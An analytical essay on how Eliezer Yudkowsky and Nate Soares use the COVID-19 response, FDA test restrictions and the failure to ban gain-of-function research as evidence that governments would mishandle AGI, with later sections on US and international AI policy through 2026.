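# COVID-19 in Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about governing AGI

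## What Yudkowsky believed about institutions, and what the pandemic added

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which spent most of its history on the mathematics of making very capable AI systems safe. MIRI focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can, or more. The alignment problem is how to make an AGI pursue what its makers intend, at least enough that it doesn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is close to solving it and that an AGI built without a solution would probably cause human extinction.

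On that view, much depends on whether governments could control AGI, and since 2020 Yudkowsky has pointed to COVID-19 as evidence that they would do it badly. But he had already worked his low opinion of institutions into a theory three years before the pandemic. Because someone who already expects failure will find examples of it in any large emergency, it matters what the theory claimed beforehand.

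### The theory of 2017

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* generalises an idea from finance to guess where society will or won't be effective at reaching widely shared goals. An amateur should not expect to find an underpriced share in a large company, because thousands of professionals would profit from finding it first. Errors do not last when people who spot them can gain by correcting them, but without that incentive an obvious error may survive for decades, even while many people inside the institution can see it. Yudkowsky calls the lack of such incentives civilizational inadequacy. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks whether an outsider could be confident that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake. He thinks this is sometimes possible, if the people setting policy have little to gain from getting it right.

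He sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the decision-maker may gain little from deciding well, or may even lose by it. In the second, the decision-maker cannot learn what others know because they have no credible way to pass it on. An honest expert and a crank both ask for trust, just as honest and dishonest used-car sellers both swear that the car is sound. In the third, the whole system is in a bad Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing course alone. Scientific journals are one of his examples. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities do so because the best work appears there. An editor who insisted on better statistics would lose authors to a rival.

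Yudkowsky's central example concerns infants who cannot digest food and are fed intravenously. Hospitals had used soybean oil as the fat in their feed since 1961, on the assumption that one fat was as good as another, and for decades many of these infants suffered liver and brain damage. He cites a trial in which doctors gave fish oil to 42 infants who already had liver damage from soybean oil. Three died and one needed a transplant, compared with twelve deaths and six transplants among 49 infants on soybean oil. The combined rate of death or transplant was 9 percent with fish oil and 37 percent with soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could supply the better formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

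According to Yudkowsky, all three causes contributed to this case. A researcher who ran the large trial needed to settle the matter would earn little credit, since journals reward discoveries over confirmations. A doctor who knew the facts could not make one alarm stand out among the thousands competing for public indignation. A hospital with better results could not use them to attract patients, because other hospitals publish no results for comparison. The existing trial was small, but the case illustrates the kind of failure the theory fits best, one that is obscure, has no villain, and is stable for a very long time.

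"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", a second text from the same year, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), applies this outlook to AI. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thought fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt about the smoke did. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because even the leading experts misjudge how near a technology is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and flew two years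 later. Yudkowsky therefore expected every sign of approaching AGI to stay open to dispute, and believed that no event short of a working AGI would make it socially safe to worry.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure," which bears more directly on governments. It holds that an institution incompetent enough to make a gross mistake will not become competent when the mistake leads to disaster. In his example, a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers in plain text will not change its practices after a leak exposes a hundred million of them. COVID-19 tested this claim to some extent, because the pandemic did have an alarm. After the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, no official risked ridicule by taking the virus seriously.

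### American testing in early 2020

The episode Yudkowsky cites most comes from the weeks before that declaration, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the United States, decided to stop hospitals from testing for COVID-19 in their own laboratories. It was his main example in a 2021 debate with Ngo about how governments might respond to AGI.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, designed its own test. According to Baird (2020), it began sending kits to about a hundred state, city and county laboratories on 5 February, sixteen days after the first confirmed American case. Until then the CDC had done all the country's testing itself, and twelve of about five hundred suspected cases had tested positive. The kits did not work properly. Press reporting collected in Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Deep structural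 problems’* (2020) describes technicians at a public laboratory in Manhattan who tried for hours to verify the test and got untrustworthy results every time.

Other laboratories could have filled the gap. Hospital laboratories could ordinarily develop tests for their own patients without asking the FDA. But on 4 February the health secretary issued an emergency declaration, meant to speed up new tests, that required each laboratory to get an authorisation first. Meanwhile the CDC rationed the tests it had. Quillette's *Don't Test, Don't Tell* (2020) describes a patient who arrived at a hospital in Sacramento on 19 February, already on a ventilator. The doctors suspected the coronavirus at once, but the patient was not tested immediately because the case did not meet the CDC's criteria.

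A forum post of March 2020, *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, gives a total of 472 tests by 1 March. That is lower than Baird's five hundred almost a month earlier, so the two figures presumably count different things, but both are in the hundreds for a country of 330 million people. The post attributes the ban on outside tests to the FDA and its parent department, not the CDC. Later retellings often miss this distinction. The FDA relaxed its rule for qualified laboratories on 29 February. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that in March the agency also let states authorise tests and cleared two companies' tests. On 12 March Anthony Fauci, head of the federal institute for infectious diseases, told lawmakers, "Yeah, it is a failing, let's admit it."

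Of the book's three causes, this story best matches the decision-maker who does not gain from a good decision. An FDA official can expect blame for clearing a test that then misleads doctors, while holding back a sound test for three weeks harms people who will mostly never learn of it. An official can therefore prefer delay without being stupid or callous.

Experts' difficulty in passing on what they know explains less, because the main facts were public. A former FDA commissioner had publicly explained the legal obstacle in early February, and the CDC itself acknowledged the faulty kits on 12 February. Still, the FDA cannot tell a careful laboratory from a careless one just by asking, and in Sacramento the people who understood the patient best had no control over the test.

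Of the three causes, a bad equilibrium fits worst. The CDC rationed tests because it had few, partly because the FDA's rule shut out other laboratories, and the CDC had no power over that rule. But the FDA could relax the rule on its own, and did so with one announcement. The rule lasted 25 days, compared with half a century for soybean oil. CDC scientists later traced the faulty test kit to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another, and none of the three causes is needed to explain an accident of that kind.

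Twenty-five days was still a very long time. *Coronavirus Justified Key Insights Thread*, a forum discussion from the spring of 2020, includes one contributor's estimate that infections in New York were doubling every three days before the lockdown. At that rate, an outbreak doubles eight times in 24 days and grows 256-fold. An institution that corrects itself within a month may be adequate for most purposes but useless against an outbreak growing that fast. This seems to describe the FDA in February 2020 better than permanent paralysis does.

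### What governments did quickly

Within two weeks of the FDA's rule change, governments were taking measures that hardly anyone had expected. *Did LessWrong call Covid-19 early?*, a sceptical post about LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, lists the dates. Italy locked down its first towns between 21 and 27 February, a quarter of its population on 8 March and the whole country on 10 March. By 13 March, when the United States declared a national emergency, sixteen states had closed their schools. Britain announced a national lockdown on 23 March.

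Another 2020 forum post, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, is more interesting because its author accepts that civilization is inadequate. The author collects failed predictions, most of which were too pessimistic. On 1 March, one respected member of the community predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. European lockdowns cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an epidemic shrinks when that number is below one. The author concludes that governments and individuals react to immediate danger much more strongly than pessimists had assumed, though with little foresight and not for long once the danger recedes.

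Vaccines came faster still by historical standards. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the first volunteer in an American trial received a dose on 16 March, and the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to fund development and manufacture in parallel, on 15 May. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December and the United States followed on 11 December. Yudkowsky is unimpressed. In the debate with Ngo, he said that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy is the limiting factor. He is roughly right about design, which took Moderna about two days. But much of the remaining time went on trials and on building up production, and trials would take time under any regulator that required evidence that a vaccine worked.

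Countries also differed widely, which is a problem for a theory about civilization as a whole. Taiwan and New Zealand contained the virus in 2020 and the United States did not, although all three have regulators, journals and elections. A defender of the theory can reply that other countries failed too. Britain's official inquiry later found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, under a single strategy dating from 2011, that it had learned too little from its own exercises, and that its scientific advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. The last finding is close to Yudkowsky's point about knowledge that cannot reach the people who make decisions. Even so, the variation between countries suggests that much of what went wrong was local and avoidable.

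### What Yudkowsky said at the time

Yudkowsky's own statements from 2020 are mostly about financial markets. On 17 February, when share prices had barely moved, he asked on Twitter how markets ought to react to an obviously looming pandemic. This was eight days before the CDC warned of severe disruption to everyday life, though the *New York Times* had reported on 2 February that many leading experts expected a pandemic. The economist Scott Sumner wrote for Econlib that April that Yudkowsky, who had long believed in efficient markets, had begun by mid-March to wonder whether markets mishandle certain unusual events. According to Sumner, Yudkowsky also made money by buying at the bottom on 23 March.

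In the spring he listed what he and other early worriers knew that the public did not, and the *Key Insights* thread reproduces the list. It includes the claims that face masks work, that the severity of an infection may depend on the initial dose, and that challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner, would save lives on balance. It also includes "a huge EMH failure", a reference to the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. The list mentions testing only as a reason estimates of the death rate might be too high, and it does not mention the FDA or the CDC.

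The failure that struck Yudkowsky most at the time was in financial markets, which his book uses as its model of competence. According to *Refactoring EMH*, the economist Robin Hanson answered his complaints by asking what his better theory was. Sumner thought the episode should weaken belief in efficient markets only a little. Earlier diseases such as SARS had had no dramatic impact after leaving China, and he saw no way to tell in advance whether a few well-informed people see further than the market or only believe they do. That defence is reasonable, but it also applies to governments, because an official who under-reacted in February faced the same uncertainty as a trader.

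Yudkowsky did not foresee the lockdowns at all. In the 2021 debate, he said "I didn't even realize that was an option!" and that he had expected the virus to rip through everything. He also granted in the debate that nobody could have forecast the FDA's exact mistake.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit for having published first. A reader of the book who was asked in January 2020 whether the FDA would obstruct something useful in an emergency would have said yes, and been right. The book describes a shortage in which the same agency took two years to let hospitals import intravenous feed from Europe. But that reader could not have said whether the obstruction would affect tests, masks or vaccines, or how long it would last, and would probably have been wrong about lockdowns, as Yudkowsky would have been. Scott Alexander, another writer close to the community, raised the general difficulty in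 Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, where he asked himself why he had not announced the pandemic two months earlier if it was so easy to foresee.

The book was meant to help readers guess where society would be effective and where it would not. By that standard, the pandemic was consistent with the theory but did little to confirm it. Yudkowsky expected regulators to be slow, but so did plenty of people before 2020 who had no theory of civilizational inadequacy. How fast governments corrected themselves and how far they went once frightened could have distinguished his view from ordinary distrust of bureaucracy, and governments did better than he had expected on both counts.

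## The inference from COVID to AGI in the 2021 debate with Richard Ngo

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for treating the pandemic as a guide to AGI on 14 September 2021, in a text chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. Ngo raised the subject of governments, partly for the benefit of later readers of the transcript, and Yudkowsky at first protested that he had no specific forecast. He was sceptical, however, of people who imagined helpful reactions from "some alternate nicer political universe" that had responded completely differently to COVID-19. At this point he was using the pandemic only to argue against other people's optimism, but about ninety minutes later he went further.

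### The forecast

Yudkowsky began with the restraint the United States and the Soviet Union showed over nuclear war, which he took as "the upper bound of attainable cooperation" because it had happened within the last hundred years. The two governments installed a direct line between their leaders. They kept provoking each other, but in ways they thought would not lead to a full nuclear exchange, and many people on both sides worked to avoid one. Yudkowsky doubted that present governments could match this. He called the hotline "lost social technology from a lost golden age" and said the United States and Russia could not set one up now if it did not already exist.

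His bound is probably a little low. He was unsure whether people from both sides had ever sat in one room and worked out how to avoid a nuclear war, but American and Soviet negotiators did much the same for years in arms-control talks, which began in 1969 and produced treaties on missiles and missile defences. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further, with every country eventually agreeing to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and no government expected them to help win a war. Governments could expect both wealth and military power from AGI, so the nuclear comparison seems better.

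Yudkowsky thought the likeliest outcome was that governments "don't" prepare for AGI, or prepare about as well as they had for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before any mortgages defaulted. He was not sure that the probability of this was above 50 percent, only that it was far higher than for any other forecast stated in as little detail. For any single government, such as the American or the British, he did put it above 50 percent. He predicted that such a government would not react to AGI in advance in a more coordinated and effective way than it had reacted to pandemics before 2020 or to mortgage defaults before 2007. He added that two governments somewhere might arrange a discussion between cabinet officials. The two probabilities are compatible because any one government is likelier to do nothing than all of them are.

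COVID-19 became central to Yudkowsky's argument when he considered the case where governments do react to AGI. He asked what rule of thumb could have let anyone predict the FDA's ban on hospital tests. The best he had found was to expect "a flabbergasting level of incompetence, doing exactly the wrong thing," in some specific way that nobody can predict. He said that anyone using this rule would at least not have been surprised by what happened in 2020.

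### Ngo's objection

Ngo replied that the same events support another lesson, that "governments will be very willing to restrict the use of novel technologies" at enormous cost, even when the risk of serious harm is small. On this reading, the FDA's conduct was bad for patients in 2020 but mildly encouraging about AGI, because an agency that holds back a useful test for fear of wrong results might also hold back a dangerous AI.

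Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic." He thought Ngo was taking a massive failure and looking for an abstract description of it that would imply exactly the right behaviour next time. Soares warned him about ad hominem. Ngo then said he was not predicting such restrictions, only arguing that Yudkowsky's view "cherrypicks pessimistic interpretations."

Yudkowsky next replied that hospitals' virus tests were well established, so Ngo's description of a novel technology did not fit them. He said the FDA was guarding against some bad results while the CDC's own test was producing bad results, and the shortage of tests was about to do much greater harm. He added that if governments really restricted any technology that posed a small risk of large harm, they would have banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, but they had not.

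The point about fit is a good one, because an agency weighing risks against each other would have counted the harm of not testing. But the FDA's conduct shows that regulators hold back things that need their permission, and in 2021 no American company needed permission to train an AI model. The same caution could therefore have kept blocking hospital tests indefinitely without affecting AGI development.

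Still, Yudkowsky believes something close to Ngo's lesson. Later in the conversation he said that the law already prevents people from building cheap factory-made houses and new cities, and he blamed "bureaucratic sclerosis" for holding back economic growth. Given that view, he can hardly find it absurd that governments might stifle AI too. He replied that regulation restrains ordinary products, but an AI that set out to consume the biosphere would not ask regulators for permission. His position is consistent, but it depends on what regulators choose to restrict and when, and the testing failure is weak evidence about either.

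Ngo also asked what rule would have forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity, since Yudkowsky's own test for a good rule was whether it could have led people to forecast 2020. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns, but he kept his rule and drew a broader lesson, that the sentences in political history books are very different from the sentences people write when they imagine politicians solving a problem. This argument is better than the incompetence rule because it draws on all of political history rather than one agency's mistake. But the history books will also include the lockdowns, which hardly anyone in 2019 would have imagined governments imposing.

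Ngo soon moved the conversation away from COVID-19, and a reader later complained that he had never really answered the charge of optimism. Ngo replied in a comment that strong forces oppose technological progress and have impeded nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. He thought this opposition was not rational enough to conclude that governments would ban all such technologies, or even the most dangerous ones. He claimed only that COVID-19 is an example of wariness about new technology as well as of government failure, and that anyone who expects this wariness not to matter for AI has to argue for it. In his replies in the debate, Yudkowsky offers no such argument apart from the example of gain-of-function research.

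### How much the rule risks

Yudkowsky arrived at the incompetence rule by looking at what had happened and asking what would have prepared him for it. A rule made that way is bound to fit the case it came from. This one also fits many other cases, because a specific but unpredictable blunder might be a ban, a delay, a subsidy or neglect. Below the transcript, Ngo made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's use of expected utility theory, a mathematical account of rational choice, to predict how AI will behave. The two had spent much of the session discussing this. Ngo wrote that theories this broad are usually flexible enough to "predict" most outcomes, so their supporters should have to commit to predictions in advance.

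Yudkowsky's general answer to such complaints was that the best political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions, often without any clearly stated theory. That is true, but people trust those forecasters because they give dates and probabilities and someone scores the results, while the incompetence rule comes with no dates, probabilities or scoring.

The rule does exclude competence, so it can be checked. Someone who applied it consistently in February 2020 would have expected the American government to botch vaccine development too, and not to pay for manufacturing before the trials were over. The rule therefore predicts the government's performance well on COVID testing but badly on vaccines. How far COVID-19 supports Yudkowsky depends heavily on which of these observations one counts.

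As an invented example, suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments would handle AGI competently, which is odds of 3 to 7. She judges a botched pandemic to be three times as likely if governments would handle AGI badly than if they would handle it well. By Bayes' rule, her odds fall to 3 to 21, or 12.5 percent. She then judges action as forceful as the lockdowns to be twice as likely from governments that would handle AGI well, which raises the odds to 6 to 21, or about 22 percent. If she also counts the vaccine programme as two-to-one evidence of competence, the odds become 12 to 21, or about 36 percent, which is higher than her original 30 percent.

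The three-to-one figure is also open to dispute, because it rests on the assumption that pandemics and AGI test much the same ability. With a ratio of 1.5 to one, the botched pandemic alone would lower her estimate only from 30 percent to about 22. AGI may be the harder problem, because governments had long experience of epidemics, written plans and daily case counts, and have nothing like that for AGI. On the other hand, controlling an epidemic means changing how whole populations behave, while only a few companies can train the most capable AI models. Yudkowsky would expect that advantage to be brief. In a chat earlier the same month, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he predicted that rival companies, hobbyists and intelligence agencies would have their own AGI within a few years of the first.

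A defender of Yudkowsky could object to weighing successes against failures. If a single serious mistake with AGI kills everyone, a success like the vaccine programme does not make up for it. Suppose governments must get five separate decisions right and have an 80 percent chance with each (these figures are also invented). They will get all five right only about a third of the time, even though they are usually competent. This version of the argument requires only that governments sometimes blunder badly, as they plainly did during COVID-19.

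Most of the pessimism, however, comes from the assumption that one mistake is fatal, which rests on Yudkowsky's views about alignment, not on the pandemic. He more or less agreed. When a participant in the earlier chat asked whether his pessimism was mainly about technical or social difficulties, he said technical. He thought that even a handful of well-coordinated projects would not know how to align an AGI powerful enough to stop others from building one. He also did not think public fear would help, because officials might turn it into an argument that "We must have Our AGI first." With Ngo, he said humanity would be "VASTLY safer" if only two actors could ever build AGI, but he still put the chance of survival in that world at no more than 50 percent.

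### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

Governments have had more time than Yudkowsky thought likely. He told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. Two months later he said only that this would not surprise him. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

His aside about two cabinet officials was the first part of the forecast to fail. In November 2023 Britain brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI, and the countries signed a declaration that the harm could be catastrophic. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test new models, and other countries copied them. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk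 about AI risk, and all of this happened without an AI disaster that caused mass casualties.

The US government then retreated from regulating AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to report their largest training runs, and at the Paris summit a month later the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (Simon, Levi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the order's constitutional problems. At the end of 2025, "They don't" was a fair description of the federal government, but less so of the European Union, which had passed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

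In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the administration spent weeks deciding how to respond. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. Given what the FDA did in February 2020, this is a very good example for Yudkowsky's argument. The order Trump signed in June was much milder and set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The legal forum Just Security pointed out that he could not have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it.

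Yet in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing." The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners with government approval, as CNN reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026).

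This is quite close to the behaviour Ngo described in 2021. A government restricted a new technology before any catastrophe occurred, at considerable cost to some of the country's most valuable companies. Officials were worried about hacking, a threat they already understood, so their actions don't show that they would move as firmly against a risk of extinction. But they got a leading model off the market within three months of an alarm, which Yudkowsky's forecast gave no reason to expect.

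The way they did it fits his forecast better. Technology executives complained of conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, and a White House official who denied that it approved releases at all. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

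One episode in September resembles the testing failure, in that an American authority was again keeping a capable laboratory from running tests. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Calling this "exactly the wrong thing" would be too strong, though. The White House had an understandable reason, to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and there is no sign yet of harm on the scale of February 2020.

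On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should monitor the alignment of models and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways." Five years earlier, a White House statement about alignment would have sounded like one of the hopeful sentences Yudkowsky made fun of, but the companies would break no law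 by failing to keep these voluntary commitments.

Congress may change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three but still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

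"They don't" was too pessimistic if taken literally. Yudkowsky's more careful version, which compares the response to AGI with preparations for pandemics before 2020, is harder to settle. Governments had plans, exercises and stockpiles then, and Britain's plan looked adequate until a disease arrived that it wasn't designed for. The audits and testing frameworks of 2026 may be just as unsuited to the problem that arises, and nobody can tell until a model goes seriously wrong. His upper bound has held up best. No treaty limits the development of AGI, and in September the White House was reluctant to share new models even with Britain.

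## Gain-of-function research as the easy case, and the dispute over warning shots

Yudkowsky mentioned gain-of-function research only in passing in the debate with Ngo, but within about a year it had become a standard reason in MIRI's circle for not relying on governments. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an old one. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, most of this work is harmless, and the term came from policy disputes rather than science. The dispute is only about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In 2011, two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

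COVID-19 made the debate over gain-of-function research more urgent because the first known cases appeared in Wuhan, where an institute collected and modified bat coronaviruses. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or came from an animal, but the argument about AGI doesn't depend on which is true. If a laboratory accident is even a plausible cause of a pandemic that killed millions, governments have strong reason to stop work that might cause another. According to the argument, governments that can't do this are unlikely to manage the much harder task of stopping companies from building AGI.

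### A challenge to the optimists

The best-known version is an April 2022 comment under "Death With Dignity," the post in which Yudkowsky told readers that humanity would probably not survive AGI. A reader had argued that a serious policy effort had a better than even chance of preventing AGI, because only a few large companies could do the research and inspectors could easily watch them. The comment's answer was "How about if you solve a ban on gain-of-function research first". According to the comment, success would bring useful experience, and failure would correct "foolish optimists" sooner. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* quotes the comment while criticising Yudkowsky's strategy, but does not name its author. The reasoning is in any case close to what Yudkowsky had told Ngo.

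The critic objected that there is probably no time to solve the easier problem first, especially if one person has to do it without the community's help. The critic added that nobody tells alignment researchers to finish an easier version of their problem before they attempt the real one. A reader answered that MIRI had done something very similar when it spent years on simplified mathematical problems about ideal agents, on the theory that anyone able to align an AGI would find them easy. A campaign for a gain-of-function ban would likewise face many of the same obstacles as a campaign against AGI. But the critic pointed out that other researchers had not waited for MIRI to finish before starting their own work, and that a practice ban that took eight years might come too late to help.

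The challenge is therefore rather poor advice. It could still be good evidence, since a government that fails an easy test is less likely to pass a hard one.

### The practice run

Soares made the case at greater length in his October 2022 essay "Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much." A warning shot is a disaster or near-disaster short of extinction that might move governments to act before a worse one. Many people who worry about AI hope for one, but Soares thought COVID-19 had already shown how governments would respond.

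In early 2021, Yudkowsky advised effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, to do everything they could to make government sane about biological risks. He called this "a practice-run for AI." He said that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not get coordination on AI.

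Soares gave several reasons why biology is the easier case. Governments often fund the laboratories, so they can stop much of the work by withdrawing the money. He said about half a dozen scientists backed the research because they find it cool and think it might help, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid progress in AI. The danger was also fresh in everyone's memory, while the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is abstract and hard to follow.

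Yet Soares reported that "despite valiant effort" the advocates had achieved "approximately nothing." No global ban was near, nor was any similarly ambitious measure that biosecurity experts might prefer. The American government was still funding research that he thought made things worse, and it was neglecting vaccine infrastructure.

Soares considered two ways of staying hopeful. One is that AI may need only small or imprecise help from governments, such as not using antitrust law to break up a company that is about to solve alignment. He said he did not really understand this view and probably could not state it as its supporters would. One reader stated it better, arguing that much of what AI policy people want is already familiar to governments, which know how to impose sanctions, buy computing power and break up large firms. That same month the United States restricted exports of advanced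 AI chips to China, a costly measure with no counterpart in biology. But the restriction was meant to keep China behind, and it did nothing to slow American companies.

The other hope is that effective altruists will have more influence on governments once they are more senior. They had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years, and most were young, so a disaster twenty years later might go differently. Soares had some sympathy for this argument, though he doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He thought anyone who expects governments to improve after a warning shot has to explain why such advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

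That seems a fair demand, but Soares declared the result quite early, less than three years after the virus appeared. A reader who worked on institutional reform said that campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. The reader gave the example of the American law that lets Medicare, the health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. That law owed a good deal to an eight-year campaign that cost $100 million.

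### How easy the easy case is

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave what he considered the only viable counterargument, that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an objectively easier one. He would still give governments perhaps a 10 percent chance of behaving sanely about AGI, and he asked for examples of their handling something harder than COVID-19.

Another commenter suggested nuclear non-proliferation. Many states would have gained a great deal from nuclear weapons, while hardly any state gains much from gain-of-function research, so preventing the spread of nuclear weapons should have been harder than restricting the research. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. If non-proliferation was harder, governments have failed at the easier task and largely succeeded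 at the harder one, so Soares can't infer failure at a hard task from failure at an easier one without further argument.

The reply was that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons to themselves, and could put pressure on the smaller states that depended on them for protection. Someone else recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, as with chemical weapons, which are of little use on a modern battlefield. Everyone wants AGI. Yudkowsky has made the same point, saying that the bomb was not a technology that would "produce streams of gold" up to some unpredictable threshold and then ignite the atmosphere.

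This is a good reason to expect trouble with AGI, but it also weakens the test. If governments ban what they don't want and keep what they do, gain-of-function research, which few people want, should have been banned long ago. Something else must have protected it. A reader of "Death With Dignity" suggested that it was protected by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research and, in the reader's view, doesn't like listening to outsiders. AI had no such agency in 2022, and officials were asking experts what to do. Another comment blamed the small number of scientists involved, because their careers depended on the outcome and the public barely cared. Governments also consult these scientists about the risks. Soares counted the researchers and found few, but their position probably mattered more than their number. The same could happen with AI, since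 much of the expertise is in the companies.

Other readers listed cases in which governments had acted firmly. Governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, reorganised security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, paid to secure former Soviet weapons, and began tracking asteroids, although none had killed anyone in a modern city. The commenter who gave most of these examples thought the response depends partly on whether a threat could affect decision-makers personally, whether the harm comes suddenly, and whether officials have a remedy ready.

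A defender of Soares answered that nobody was claiming governments always fail. Soares thinks handling AGI is harder than anything governments have achieved, including their best work on nuclear weapons and the millennium bug. Relying on them therefore means relying on unprecedented performance, and anyone doing so would want some sign that advocates can produce it. COVID-19 was probably the last good chance to look for such a sign before AGI, and none appeared.

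This is the most defensible reading of the argument, and it relies much less on the pandemic as evidence. Most of the pessimism now comes from the belief that governing AGI is harder than anything governments have done, and someone who holds that belief would already have been pessimistic in 2019. Even a successful ban on gain-of-function research would have done little to change that person's mind, since governments had already achieved at least as much with the chemical weapons treaty. The defender more or less conceded this by calling the conclusion "overdetermined."

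### How hard anyone tried

A government's failure to ban gain-of-function research is also weaker evidence that it could not handle AGI if hardly anyone pressed for a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when advocates press hard, a government able to handle AGI would grant a ban 90 percent of the time, and a government unable to handle AGI would grant one half the time. Failure is then five times as likely from the second government (50 percent against 10), which is strong evidence. If hardly anyone presses, and the chances of a ban fall to 20 and 10 percent, failure is nearly as likely from the first government as from the second (80 percent against 90), and is almost no evidence.

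Soares's readers doubted that the effort to ban gain-of-function research had been valiant. One remarked that nobody had named any campaign or policy paper. Another said that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that even the biosecurity people mostly worked on other things. Some experts in the field apparently thought there were easier ways to make the world safer than a gain-of-function ban. A reader of *The case for Doing Something Else* roughly estimated that if banning AGI research were half as hard as alignment, and banning gain-of-function research a tenth as hard as banning AGI research, the community's effort so far would still not have been enough.

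In the clearest defeat on record, Congress dropped the $30 billion for pandemic preparedness that President Biden's Build Back Better plan had at first included. A commenter who discussed the loss thought the proposal had too little popular support and that the White House could have fought harder for it. This failure followed a real attempt, so it supports Soares better than the lack of a ban does.

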